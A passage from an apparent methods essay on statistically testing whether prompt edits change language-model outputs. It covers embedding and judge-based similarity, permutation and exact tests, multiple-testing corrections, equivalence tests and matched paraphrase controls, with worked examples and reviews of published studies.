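| Jasper embeddings | 4 of 4 | 0.03–0.09 | 4 of 4 | 0.04–0.48 |
| Stella embeddings | 4 of 4 | 0.03–0.08 | 4 of 4 | 0.04–0.41 |
| Kalm embeddings | 4 of 4 | 0.02–0.05 | 4 of 4 | 0.05–0.35 |
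| BLEU | 1 of 4 | 0.19–0.40 | 3 of 4 | 0.26–0.66 |
| ROUGE-1 | 2 of 4 | 0.16–0.36 | 3 of 4 | 0.22–0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 of 4 | 0.18–0.34 | 2 of 4 | 0.21–0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 of 4 | 0.19–0.28 | 1 of 4 | 0.20–0.33 |

None of the medical roles had a significant effect with Ada, an OpenAI embedding model, but all of them did with the other three embedding models. The scales also differ so much that a threshold for one embedding model can't be carried over to another: an effect of 0.21 was not significant with Ada, while one of 0.02 was significant with Kalm.

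Rauba and colleagues argue that the pattern across roles is stable, with the child and the comedian always having the largest effects. This is true for three of the embedding models. With Ada, the child still has the largest effect, but the comedian has the smallest of the four non-medical roles.

We can't tell from these results which embedding model is best, because nobody marked whether the outputs differed in substance. Ada's result is a false negative if the advice changed when the language model acted as a nurse, and the other three results are false positives if only the tone changed. Rauba and colleagues warn against BLEU and ROUGE because these metrics compare words rather than meanings, yet BLEU separated the comedian (0.65) and the child (0.66) from the doctor (0.19). Comedians and children use different words from doctors, so a metric can separate these roles by responding to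 style alone.

The results also depend on how the two sets of similarities are compared. In another experiment with the same eight roles, the effect was significant for two roles using JSD and for all eight using energy distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. The significance results for the medical roles therefore varied by measure, although the paper's summary describes the significance results as consistent across measures.

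Prompt length also affected the results. When Rauba and colleagues varied it from 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900. Adding a role may change the output less when the prompt is long, or the score may be worse at detecting the change. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Clusters and semantic entropy

A tester can also group outputs by meaning instead of measuring how similar two outputs are. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) does this to find confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. The method samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, the same two-way test we used to check paraphrases. It then computes entropy from the share of answers in each cluster. High entropy means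 the answers disagree, so any one of them is more likely to be wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method consistently found errors better than the model's token-level confidence did.

Semantic entropy shows how much the answers to one prompt vary. To learn whether an edit changed them, we have to compare the clusters' frequencies. Suppose we collect 20 free-text replies to each of three versions of the expense claim:

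| Version | Pays in full | Asks for an itemised receipt | Refuses | Semantic entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Rewording | 14 | 5 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Higher price | 1 | 3 | 16 | 0.88 |

The original and the $62 claim have the same entropy, although most of the decisions reversed. The total variation distance from the original's cluster shares is 0.75 for the price edit and 0.10 for the rewording. Two samples of 20 from the original's distribution would differ by about 0.12 on average, so these replies give no evidence that the rewording had an effect.

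For this comparison, the tester has to cluster the outputs from both prompts together. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this to measure how much an instruction to express uncertainty changes a model's answers. A judge model compares each response with a randomly chosen member of each existing cluster, and the response starts a new cluster if it matches none of them. The paper checks the clusters against manual ones for only ten questions.

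The order of the responses can affect the clusters this procedure produces. A judge might match "We'll pay the claim" with both "We'll pay you $42" and "We'll pay once your manager agrees", but not match those two with each other. All three may end up in one cluster if "We'll pay the claim" comes first, but there will be two clusters if it comes last. A tester can shuffle the responses and repeat the clustering to see whether the clusters change.

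Algorithms that cluster embeddings have a similar problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compares responses to "Write a metaphor about time" and "Write a metaphor involving time", using 50 responses to each wording from each of 13 models. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points, found ten clusters under both wordings. A second method, which chooses the number of clusters by statistical fit, gave unstable counts under either wording. Even HDBSCAN's matching counts are weak evidence that the wording had no effect, because two sets of ten clusters can differ in meaning or frequency.

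Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, adds the prompt to the clustering. The method, called Semantic Divergence Metrics (SDM), starts with ten paraphrases of a prompt and four responses to each. It embeds every sentence in the prompts and responses, sorts all the sentences into topics, and computes

score = (0.7 × JSD + 0.3 × W) / H(P)

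where JSD compares the topics of the responses with those of the prompts, W is the least average movement that would turn one set of embeddings into the other (the Wasserstein distance), and H(P) is the entropy of the prompts' topics.

This score compares responses with prompts rather than with one another, so it doesn't work as an invariance test. An approval and a refusal of the expense claim would both mention the dinner, the limit and the receipt, so they could match the prompt's topics equally well. Halperin tested seven prompts on GPT-4o. The lowest score, 0.11, came from a request to explain an invented connection between particle physics and Baroque music. A factual request about the Hubble telescope in the same experiment scored 0.19. Halperin concludes that the score measures stability rather than truth, since the model gave similar made-up answers every time. Part of the gap comes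 from dividing by the prompts' entropy. Without that division, the scores would be 0.28 and 0.36.

Halperin also argues that semantic entropy is unreliable, because in another experiment it was higher for a factual prompt about Hubble than for an interpretation of *Hamlet*. But that experiment clustered individual sentences instead of whole answers. An answer with eight sentences about eight different facts would have an entropy of 3 bits even if the model repeated it word for word every time. The higher entropy for the Hubble prompt may reflect the variety of facts within each answer rather than disagreement between answers.

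### A language model as the judge

A judge model can compare just the parts of the output that matter. As with paraphrases, it helps to ask for separate ratings, in this case of whether two replies give the same decision, the same amount and the same conditions. Unlike a cosine similarity, these ratings also show what changed.

Comparing pairs takes many calls. With 20 replies to each of two prompts, there are 400 pairs across the prompts and 380 within them. If the possible decisions are known, the judge can sort each reply into a fixed category, which takes 40 calls. The categories should include "other", since an unexpected decision, such as paying half the claim, could otherwise be put in the wrong category. The tester should read the replies sorted into "other".

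Embedding outputs is much cheaper than having a judge compare them. Rauba and colleagues estimate that embedding 100 million tokens cost between $2 and $13 in January 2025, depending on the embedding model. One option is to embed all the outputs and have the judge compare only a sample of pairs. The sample should include pairs with high similarity, because those are the most likely to contain a negation that the embeddings missed.

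A judge can be wrong, as in Hua and colleagues' study, even when it has the correct answer to compare with. Two replies to an employee have no correct answer to be compared with. The judge should see each pair of replies in both orders, because a verdict that changes with the order is unreliable.

### Calibrating a score against people

Rauba and colleagues assume that if people find two pairs of outputs equally similar, the embeddings of both pairs will be equally far apart. A tester can check this assumption with an invariance test and a sensitivity test of the score itself. The table compares the reply "We will repay the $42" with five others:

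| Second reply | Same substance? | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not repay the $42." | No | Negation |
| "We will repay $24." | No | A changed number |
| "We will repay the $42 once your manager agrees." | No | An added condition |
| "Good news! The $42 is on its way to you." | Yes | Style |
| A full paragraph that thanks the employee, quotes the policy and repays the $42 | Yes | Length |

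A good score puts the first three replies further from the original than the last two. Jaccard overlap fails this test because it rates the negated reply, which shares five of six distinct words with the original, as closer than the cheerful one, which shares only "the" and "$42". Testing on a few dozen such sets will show whether an embedding model or a judge does better.

Constructed pairs help find specific weaknesses, but real outputs contain a different mix of changes, so the tester uses real outputs to set a threshold. Several people mark pairs of these outputs as the same or different in substance, without knowing which prompts produced them. Both outputs in a pair should be responses to the same item. A reply about a dinner and one about a taxi are easy to tell apart by topic, so including such pairs would make the score look more accurate than it is.

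Suppose people mark 100 pairs as the same and 100 as different, and the tester counts a pair as different if its cosine similarity is below a threshold. The errors might be:

| Threshold | False alarms among the 100 same pairs | Misses among the 100 different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 46 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 9 |

The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. After choosing one, the tester should count the errors again on new pairs, because the threshold that looks best on one set does so partly by chance. The measured error rates are also uncertain. With eight false alarms in 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 4% to 15%.

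Known error rates allow the tester to correct the result. If q is the share of pairs that the score counts as different, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the estimated true share is

d = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose f is still 8% and m is still 20% on new pairs at the 0.85 threshold. In the main test, 18% of pairs with one output from the original prompt and one from the rewording are scored as different, as are 12% of pairs of outputs from the same prompt. The corrected shares are 14% and 6%, so the estimated effect of the rewording is 8 percentage points instead of 6.

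The correction works only if the error rates are the same for pairs of outputs from different prompts as for pairs from one prompt. If the rewording is more formal, the model may reply more formally, and the change in style could raise the false-alarm rate between the prompts to 14%. The corrected share for those pairs would then be 6%, the same as for repeated outputs to one prompt, and the effect would disappear. The marked pairs should therefore include enough examples of each type of edit to estimate error rates for each type separately. The tester also needs new marked pairs after switching to another embedding model or kind of task. Halperin found no single threshold that worked for both factual and creative prompts, and recommends calibrating on labelled examples from the field where the score will be used.

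## Testing whether two prompts produce different outputs

To find out whether an edit had an effect, the tester has to compare the difference between the two sets of outputs with the differences that sampling noise alone would produce. This comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both prompts had the same output distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

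### Shuffling the outputs

Rauba and colleagues, whose similarity measures we compared in the previous section, developed a test for free text called distribution-based perturbation analysis. The tester samples the same number of outputs from each prompt, then calculates the similarities between pairs of outputs from the original prompt and between pairs with one output from each prompt. A single score, such as the JSD, measures how much the two sets of similarities differ.

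To see what chance would produce, the tester pools all the outputs, deals them at random into two new sets of the same size and recalculates the score. If the edit had no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt an output came from, so the observed score should look like a typical shuffled one. After B shuffles, c of which give a score at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

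The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so p cannot be zero. Shuffling reuses the same outputs, so it needs no new model calls, which are usually the main expense.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose we have four replies to the $42 claim and four to the $62 claim. Any two replies to the same claim have a similarity of 0.9, and any two replies to different claims have a similarity of 0.5. As a simpler score than the JSD, we take the mean similarity within the first set minus the mean similarity across the sets, which is 0.4. There are only 70 ways to choose four of the eight replies for the first set, so we can check them all:

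| Replies to the $42 claim in the first set | Number of splits | Mean similarity within the first set | Mean similarity across the sets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.07 |

Only 2 of the 70 splits match the observed gap, so p is 2/70, or 0.029. With three replies per prompt, the same pattern gives 2 of 20 splits, so p is 0.10. The replies to the two claims are just as clearly separated, but three per prompt are too few for a significant result.

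### Why the test shuffles outputs and not similarity scores

The test shuffles the outputs rather than the similarity scores, because each output contributes to many scores and so the scores aren't independent. Suppose we have 20 replies to each of two prompts. One reply to the edited prompt is odd and has a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.9. A single odd reply is no evidence that the edit had an effect. If we shuffle the outputs, the odd reply lands in the edited prompt's set half the time, so p is 0.5.

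But that reply produces 20 low scores among the 400 between the sets and none among the 190 within the original set. If we shuffled the 590 scores as though they were independent, all 20 low scores would rarely land in the group of 400 again, so p would be about 0.0004.

In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, an earlier version of the work, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) assumed that the similarity scores were interchangeable, although the appendix describes shuffling outputs. In the 2025 version, they explicitly shuffle outputs because the scores are correlated.

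With several items, the tester should shuffle outputs only within each item, since replies about a dinner and a taxi differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, do this to detect changes in models that run on a provider's servers, adding up the differences over a fixed set of prompts. Each check takes 800 short requests. In trials, the method detected a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the first check after each change, but it took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

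### Changes that the comparison can miss

Rauba and colleagues' score ignores the similarities among replies to the edited prompt, so it can miss a large effect. Suppose two replies have a similarity of 1 if they make the same decision and 0 otherwise. The model approves the original claim half the time and the edited claim every time. Half the pairs within the original set match, and so do half the pairs across the two sets, so the expected difference is zero even though the approval rate rose by 50 percentage points.

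Energy distance solves this problem by subtracting the average distance within each set from twice the average distance between the sets. Here it is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0, or 0.5. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses it to test the effect of replacing single words with close neighbours.

Leshin and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, energy distance is zero only if the two distributions match. Cosine distance doesn't meet these conditions. It makes the energy distance twice the shift from the previous section, which misses changes that cancel out in the average embedding. The straight-line distance between embeddings avoids this problem.

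### The persona study

Rauba and colleagues ran their test on nine models, all now old, using the healthcare question and eight roles from the previous section. They expected only the non-medical roles to change the output. The scores are JSDs:

| Model | Scores for medical roles | Significant | Scores for other roles | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.15–0.32 | 2 of 4 |
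| GPT-3.5 | 0.17–0.21 | 0 of 4 | 0.24–0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.19–0.36 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.19–0.33 | 2 of 4 | 0.17–0.27 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17–0.41 | 3 of 4 | 0.14–0.23 | 0 of 4 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.13–0.29 | 1 of 4 | 0.12–0.28 | 1 of 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.16–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.20–0.24 | 0 of 4 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.13–0.26 | 0 of 4 | 0.17–0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20–0.31 | 1 of 4 | 0.20–0.37 | 1 of 4 |

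GPT-4 scored between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles, but none of these effects was significant. Shuffled outputs often scored as high, probably because small samples inflate the JSD. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with its null distribution, the range of scores that shuffling produces. A threshold from one model also can't be applied to another, since a score of 0.27 was not significant for GPT-4 as a child but 0.24 was significant for Gemma 2 as a nurse.

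Rauba and colleagues conclude that only the larger models reacted to the roles as expected. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception among the smaller models, since it matched GPT-3.5 and did slightly better than GPT-4. Gemma 2 did the opposite of what they expected. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt showed no significant effects, either because they ignored the roles or because their outputs varied too much for the test to detect an effect.

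### The cardiovascular study and the ROC curve

In a second study, Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on a patient's risk of heart disease under the guidelines of NICE, England's health guidance body. Some edits should not have affected the advice, such as a new name for the patient. Others changed the patient's cholesterol or diabetes status enough to require different advice. Some edits are hard to classify. One pair of example prompts differs only in whether the patient's body mass index is 30 or 29, a small change that crosses a common threshold for obesity.

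The true positive rate is the share of relevant edits with a significant effect, and the false positive rate is the same share for irrelevant edits. Both depend on the p-value threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. Suppose six edits to the expense claim give these p-values:

| Edit | Type | p-value |
|---|---|---|
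| $62 for $42 | Relevant | 0.001 |
| Receipt lost | Relevant | 0.009 |
| "Harbour Grill" for "Bella Roma" | Irrelevant | 0.03 |
| A limit of $40 for $50 | Relevant | 0.20 |
| "The restaurant opened in 2011" added | Irrelevant | 0.40 |
| "You are an experienced accountant" added | Irrelevant | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is zero. At 0.05, the false positive rate rises to 1/3 and the true positive rate stays the same. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant edit has a lower p-value than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. This holds for eight of the nine pairs here, so the AUC is 0.89. A model that ignores the prompt would score about 0.5.

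The best model can depend on how many false positives the user accepts. In the cardiovascular study, Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when the false positive rate was limited to 1%, but Mistral 7B had the highest at 5%. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 100 irrelevant edits, because with fewer, a single false positive puts the rate above 1%.

At a threshold of 0.05, a perfectly invariant model would still have a false positive rate of about 5%, so only the excess over 5% indicates over-sensitivity. A true positive shows only that the output changed, and the new advice may be wrong. Rauba and colleagues recommend using the AUC only to compare models on the same task. The models should also produce the same number of outputs per prompt, because tests on larger samples detect smaller effects.

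### Exact tests for yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no answers, Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value over every possible shuffle, without simulation. In our earlier example, the model approved the original claim 18 times out of 20 and the claim from the new restaurant 15 times out of 20, so it refused the first twice and the second five times. If we randomly divided the 40 answers into two sets of 20, the seven refusals would split at least this unevenly about 41% of the time (p ≈ 0.41). Comparing the original claim with the $62 claim, which the model approved 3 times out of 20, gives a p-value of about 0.000003.

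McNemar's test is the usual choice when there are many items and each has a single answer per prompt. It uses only the items whose answers flipped and treats the direction of each flip as a coin toss. Nine flips from "yes" to "no" and one the other way give a p-value of 0.021. Five flips each way give a p-value of 1, even if those ten items are a tenth of the total. The test can detect a change in the overall approval rate, but not flips that cancel out.

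### Correcting for many tests

If an edit has no effect, one test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 12 independent tests have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004 here and keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. It also makes real effects harder to detect, so telling 90% approval from 75% with 80% power would take about 170 outputs per prompt instead of 97.

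The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and detects at least as many effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With the six p-values in the table above, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0083, so only the price edit is significant. Under Holm, the lost receipt edit is also significant, because its p-value of 0.009 is below 0.05/5 = 0.01.

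Rauba and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests, but they did not correct the significance levels in their persona study. They found 18 significant effects in 72 tests, compared with three or four expected by chance. Only two, both for the comedian persona, had p-values below 0.001, so at most two would meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0007. Meeting that threshold also requires at least 1,439 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(1 + B).

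Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they tested whether edits to patient descriptions affected medical advice more than paraphrases did. They ran 120 tests in groups of 12, with a threshold of 0.05/12, and only five were significant. If there were no real effects, we would expect 0.5 false positives across the 120 tests. The five results are not independent findings, because they all came from one model and one edit, which added expressive language.

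Checking the p-value after every few outputs and stopping once it is significant also increases false alarms. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this, as does using a method designed for repeated checks. Leshin and colleagues use e-values, which measure evidence and remain valid however often the tester checks them.

### Why a non-significant result does not establish invariance

The p-value of 0.41 for the new restaurant is compatible with no effect, but also with a real fall in approval from 90% to 75%. With 20 outputs per prompt, Fisher's test would detect a fall that large only about 14% of the time. A tester who treated non-significant results as proof of invariance could therefore pass almost any model by collecting too few outputs.

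With enough outputs, even very small effects become statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "yes" answers was 87.0% without the dots and 94.8% with them. With 168,700 outputs per question, the p-value was close to zero, but the p-value alone doesn't show whether a difference of 7.8 percentage points matters. About 210 outputs per question would usually be enough to detect this difference, so it isn't tiny. In one description of the experiment, the wording also changes from "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not be the only cause.

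Acharyya and colleagues propose testing a new prompt against a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent. The test finds a difference only if the new prompt's approval rate is far enough from the rate of every prompt sampled from the set. Their error guarantee at the 10% level required at least two million outputs in this example.

An equivalence test is a simpler way to show that an effect is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then tests two hypotheses about the true difference d:

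H₁: d ≤ −Δ and H₂: d ≥ +Δ

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, this shifts the burden of proof, because the tester has to demonstrate equivalence. In practice, the tester can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, the rule that *M-GATE* (2026) uses to compare outputs at two temperatures. With a margin of 5 points, the average effect of a rewording on approval could lead to any of these results:

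| Average effect, points | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4.0 | −4.6 to 8.6 | No | Not established |
| 9 | 2.0 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | No |

The second row is possible because a difference can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, reports this for four models. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for each, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

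The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. If a company handles 10,000 claims a year, a shift of 5 points would change the decision on 500 of them. The tester must also choose the margin before seeing the results, because any two prompts will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also reports results for a stricter and a looser margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest margin at which equivalence holds, so readers can apply their own standard. With a margin of 5 points, it found one system equivalent to GPT-5.2. It did not find a second system equivalent, because that would have required a margin of 12 points.

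Showing that two prompts are equivalent usually takes more data than detecting a large difference. If both prompts have a true approval rate of 90%, about 620 outputs per prompt give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 percentage points. Treating related items as independent is especially risky here because it makes equivalence too easy to claim. *M-GATE* acknowledges this simplification in its pooled translation results, where the same English sentences recur across languages.

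Two prompts can be equivalent on average even when they produce different outputs on individual items, because the changes can cancel out. To check for this, a tester can calculate the excess flip rate, which is the flip rate between the two prompts minus the average flip rate between repeated outputs to the same prompt. Only the upper end of its confidence interval has to be below the margin. For independently sampled yes-or-no answers, the excess flip rate equals the average squared change in approval, so the margin has to be small. An excess of 5 percentage points would allow approval to shift by 22 points on every item, while an excess of 1 point would limit the typical shift to 10 points.

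## Separating the effect of meaning from the effect of wording

Suppose each expense claim names the employee, and the model's answers change when "James" becomes "Julia". A significance test can show that the change isn't sampling noise, but not that the model treats men and women differently. The edit also changed the wording, and some models change their answers after almost any edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues argue that this problem affects every test that edits a fact. Their remedy is a matched paraphrase control, a wording change of about the same size as the edit under test. Here are invented results for 1,000 claims, with one output per prompt:

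| What changes between the two prompts | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt twice) | 9% |
| "reimburses" for "repays" | 13% |
| "Julia" for "James" | 14% |
| "$62" for "$42" | 85% |

Changing the name flips 5 percentage points more answers than repeating the prompt does, a clearly significant difference with 1,000 claims. But substituting a synonym flips 4 points more than repeating the prompt. That leaves 1 point for the employee's gender, which is well within chance. Changing the price flips far more answers than repeating the prompt or substituting a synonym, so the model must be responding to the price.

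### Why an edit to a fact is never only that

In causal inference, a treatment has a well-defined effect only if all versions of it have the same effect. "Losing weight" fails this condition because people lose weight through diet, exercise or illness, which affect their health differently. Edits to prompts have the same problem. To change a patient in a prompt from male to female, a tester can replace "man" with "woman", change the pronouns or add "Sex: female". If the model responds differently to these versions, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

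Yang and colleagues list three ways to handle an edit that can be worded in more than one way. A tester can define the edit so narrowly that only one version exists, try many versions to see whether the effect holds, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use a form of the last approach, with harmless edits to measure how much of the effect the change in wording could produce.

Some datasets also contain unintended wording differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts that varied people's race, gender and age. After the race terms were removed and "a" and "an" were corrected, 1,729 of the 1,890 groups that should have differed only by race still differed in wording. The same was true of 1,034 of the 1,050 groups for age. A tester can run this check in minutes by deleting the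 edited words from both prompts and comparing the remaining text.

### Building a matched paraphrase

The control has to match the edit's size because larger rewordings flip more answers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions to five different degrees. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% for managing at home and from 5% to 13% for visiting a clinic. It stayed flat for resources, where the model answered "yes" almost every time.

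They set the size of the control paraphrase by counting the tokens that the fact edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and dividing by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original, with feedback on how many tokens it changed, and has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that does not exceed the target. In one description, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the control changed only "somewhat" to "fairly" in a phrase about an "intense ache".

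The procedure works well for small edits. Of the 200 controls for gender edits, 196 were within the tolerance. When the fact edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 controls were within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. A control that changes too little makes the fact edit look more influential than it is, but it can't explain why an edit had no significant effect.

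Edits that match in number of tokens can also differ in where they change the prompt. In an experiment with exam questions, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, whereas the gender swap changed words throughout the question. If a model is more sensitive to changes in some places than in others, the two edits are not equally disruptive.

The comparison then uses both edits to each item:

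excess_i = D(original_i, fact edit_i) − D(original_i, paraphrase_i)

where D is a divergence score such as the JSD. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average excess is above zero. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples of items with replacement and recalculate the difference each time, always keeping an item's two edits together.

### Gender swaps in medical questions

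The exam questions came from MedQA, a benchmark of medical cases with four possible answers. Yang and colleagues removed questions in which gender was medically relevant, which left 919, and tested two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, matched paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

Without the control, a reader might conclude that gender changes the smaller model's diagnosis in one case out of seven, but the comparison with the control gives no evidence that gender affects this model. The paper's summary gives only the 8B result, but the difference for the 70B model was significant, and its difference in JSD was also significant (p = 0.016).

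The two results are compatible with the same gender effect. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals for the excess flip rate of roughly −2 to 3 points for the 8B model and 0 to 3 points for the 70B model. Both intervals include an effect of 2 points and exclude any near 15.

### Most effects on MedPerturb don't exceed the control

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains clinical cases with edits to gender and style. Clinicians and models answered the same questions about home care, clinic visits and resources, and the original analysis found that the edits influenced the models more than the clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 100 cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with matched paraphrases. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain language such as "maybe", or added expressive language such as "really".

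Only 5 of the 120 tests in the previous section remained significant after correction, all of them for expressive language on the 8B model. The largest effect was on the question about managing at home, where expressive language flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the control did. No gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The measured effect of the style edits depended heavily on the control. Yang and colleagues also tried adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" to each case, which usually changed far fewer tokens than the style edits did. Expressive language flipped answers more often than this sentence did, by 26 percentage points on the 8B model and 10 on the 70B model. Compared with the matched paraphrase, the differences were 17 and 2 points.

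Subtracting sampling noise would not have been enough to isolate the effect of meaning. For each case, Yang and colleagues collected ten outputs to the original prompt and ten to each edited version, then shuffled them within cases, as in the permutation tests described earlier. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than sampling noise, but only two of those 14 also showed a significant effect against the paraphrase control.

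Wording may not have caused those 12 effects. Yang and colleagues point out that the two tests differ in more than the control. The noise test used the sampled answers, while the paraphrase test used next-token probabilities or a majority vote over three outputs. Showing that two sets of outputs differ is also easier than showing that one difference is larger than another, especially with 100 cases.

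### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A control paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the test too conservative. The paper acknowledges that if a paraphrase shifts the emphasis of a clinical case, the model may have good reason to change its answer. The test still counts these changes as sensitivity to wording, and the effect of the edited fact has to exceed them to be significant. A result that isn't significant may therefore still hide a real effect.

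One of their published examples has this fault. The patient's original message describes pain in the arms after sneezing and ends with "Should I be worried?!" The paraphrase says the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether to "consider this urgent". A clinician could reasonably use that new detail when deciding whether the patient should come in.

Such faults may be common in the larger paraphrases. On the question about visiting a clinic, the controls for uncertain language flipped the 70B model's answers more often than the uncertain language itself did, by 10 percentage points. The controls usually changed fewer tokens, so this is hard to explain unless some of them also changed the meaning. The controls for gender edits were small, so they were less likely to have this problem. Testers should check the meaning of control paraphrases as carefully as that of any other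 edit.

### Checking that the method can find an effect

A method that never found an effect would also produce mostly null results, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs on edits with known effects. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", a question whose answer should change every time. It changed in 87% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for the 70B model, while the paraphrases changed almost no answers.

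As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question about gender. For the 8B model, four of the five scores were not significantly higher than for the paraphrase. The fifth, KL, was barely significant (p = 0.046), which is unsurprising among this many tests. The 70B model showed little effect.

The positive control was an extremely easy case, so it provides little evidence about whether the method can find small effects. Yang and colleagues tested this with simulations that added effects of known size to the models' real outputs. JSD and KL usually detected moderate effects that the flip rate and the phi coefficient almost always missed. When there was no effect, the false alarm rate averaged 4.3%.

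JSD and KL capture changes in probability that don't change the answer, which the flip rate misses. This matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. On the question about resources, the 8B model's answer was "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so small edits could change its probabilities but almost never its answers.

### A small gender effect in biographies

Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models choose the profession for each of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, half of them women, from the Bias-in-Bios collection. They measured the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to that of "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by 0.52 for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 32B model. They had predicted a decrease, and chance is an implausible explanation for it (p far below 10⁻²⁰).

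The gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, or about one biography in 150. The log-odds for different biographies had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so most were too far from zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. Lowering the log-odds from 15 to 14.5 leaves the probability of "professor" above 99.999%, but lowering them from 0.2 to −0.3 reduces it from 55% to 43% and flips the answer.

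On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the 8B model was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the JSD still was (p = 0.00002). A tester should therefore report both probability scores, which give better evidence that an effect exists, and the flip rate, which better shows how many decisions the effect changes.

The signed shift also matters, because an edit can change outputs no more than a paraphrase does and still push them all in the same direction. This applies to Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Changing the person from white to each of the other three racial groups raised them by 0.69 to 0.89. Yet none of the 14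 changes in race, gender or age had a significant effect compared with a matched paraphrase.

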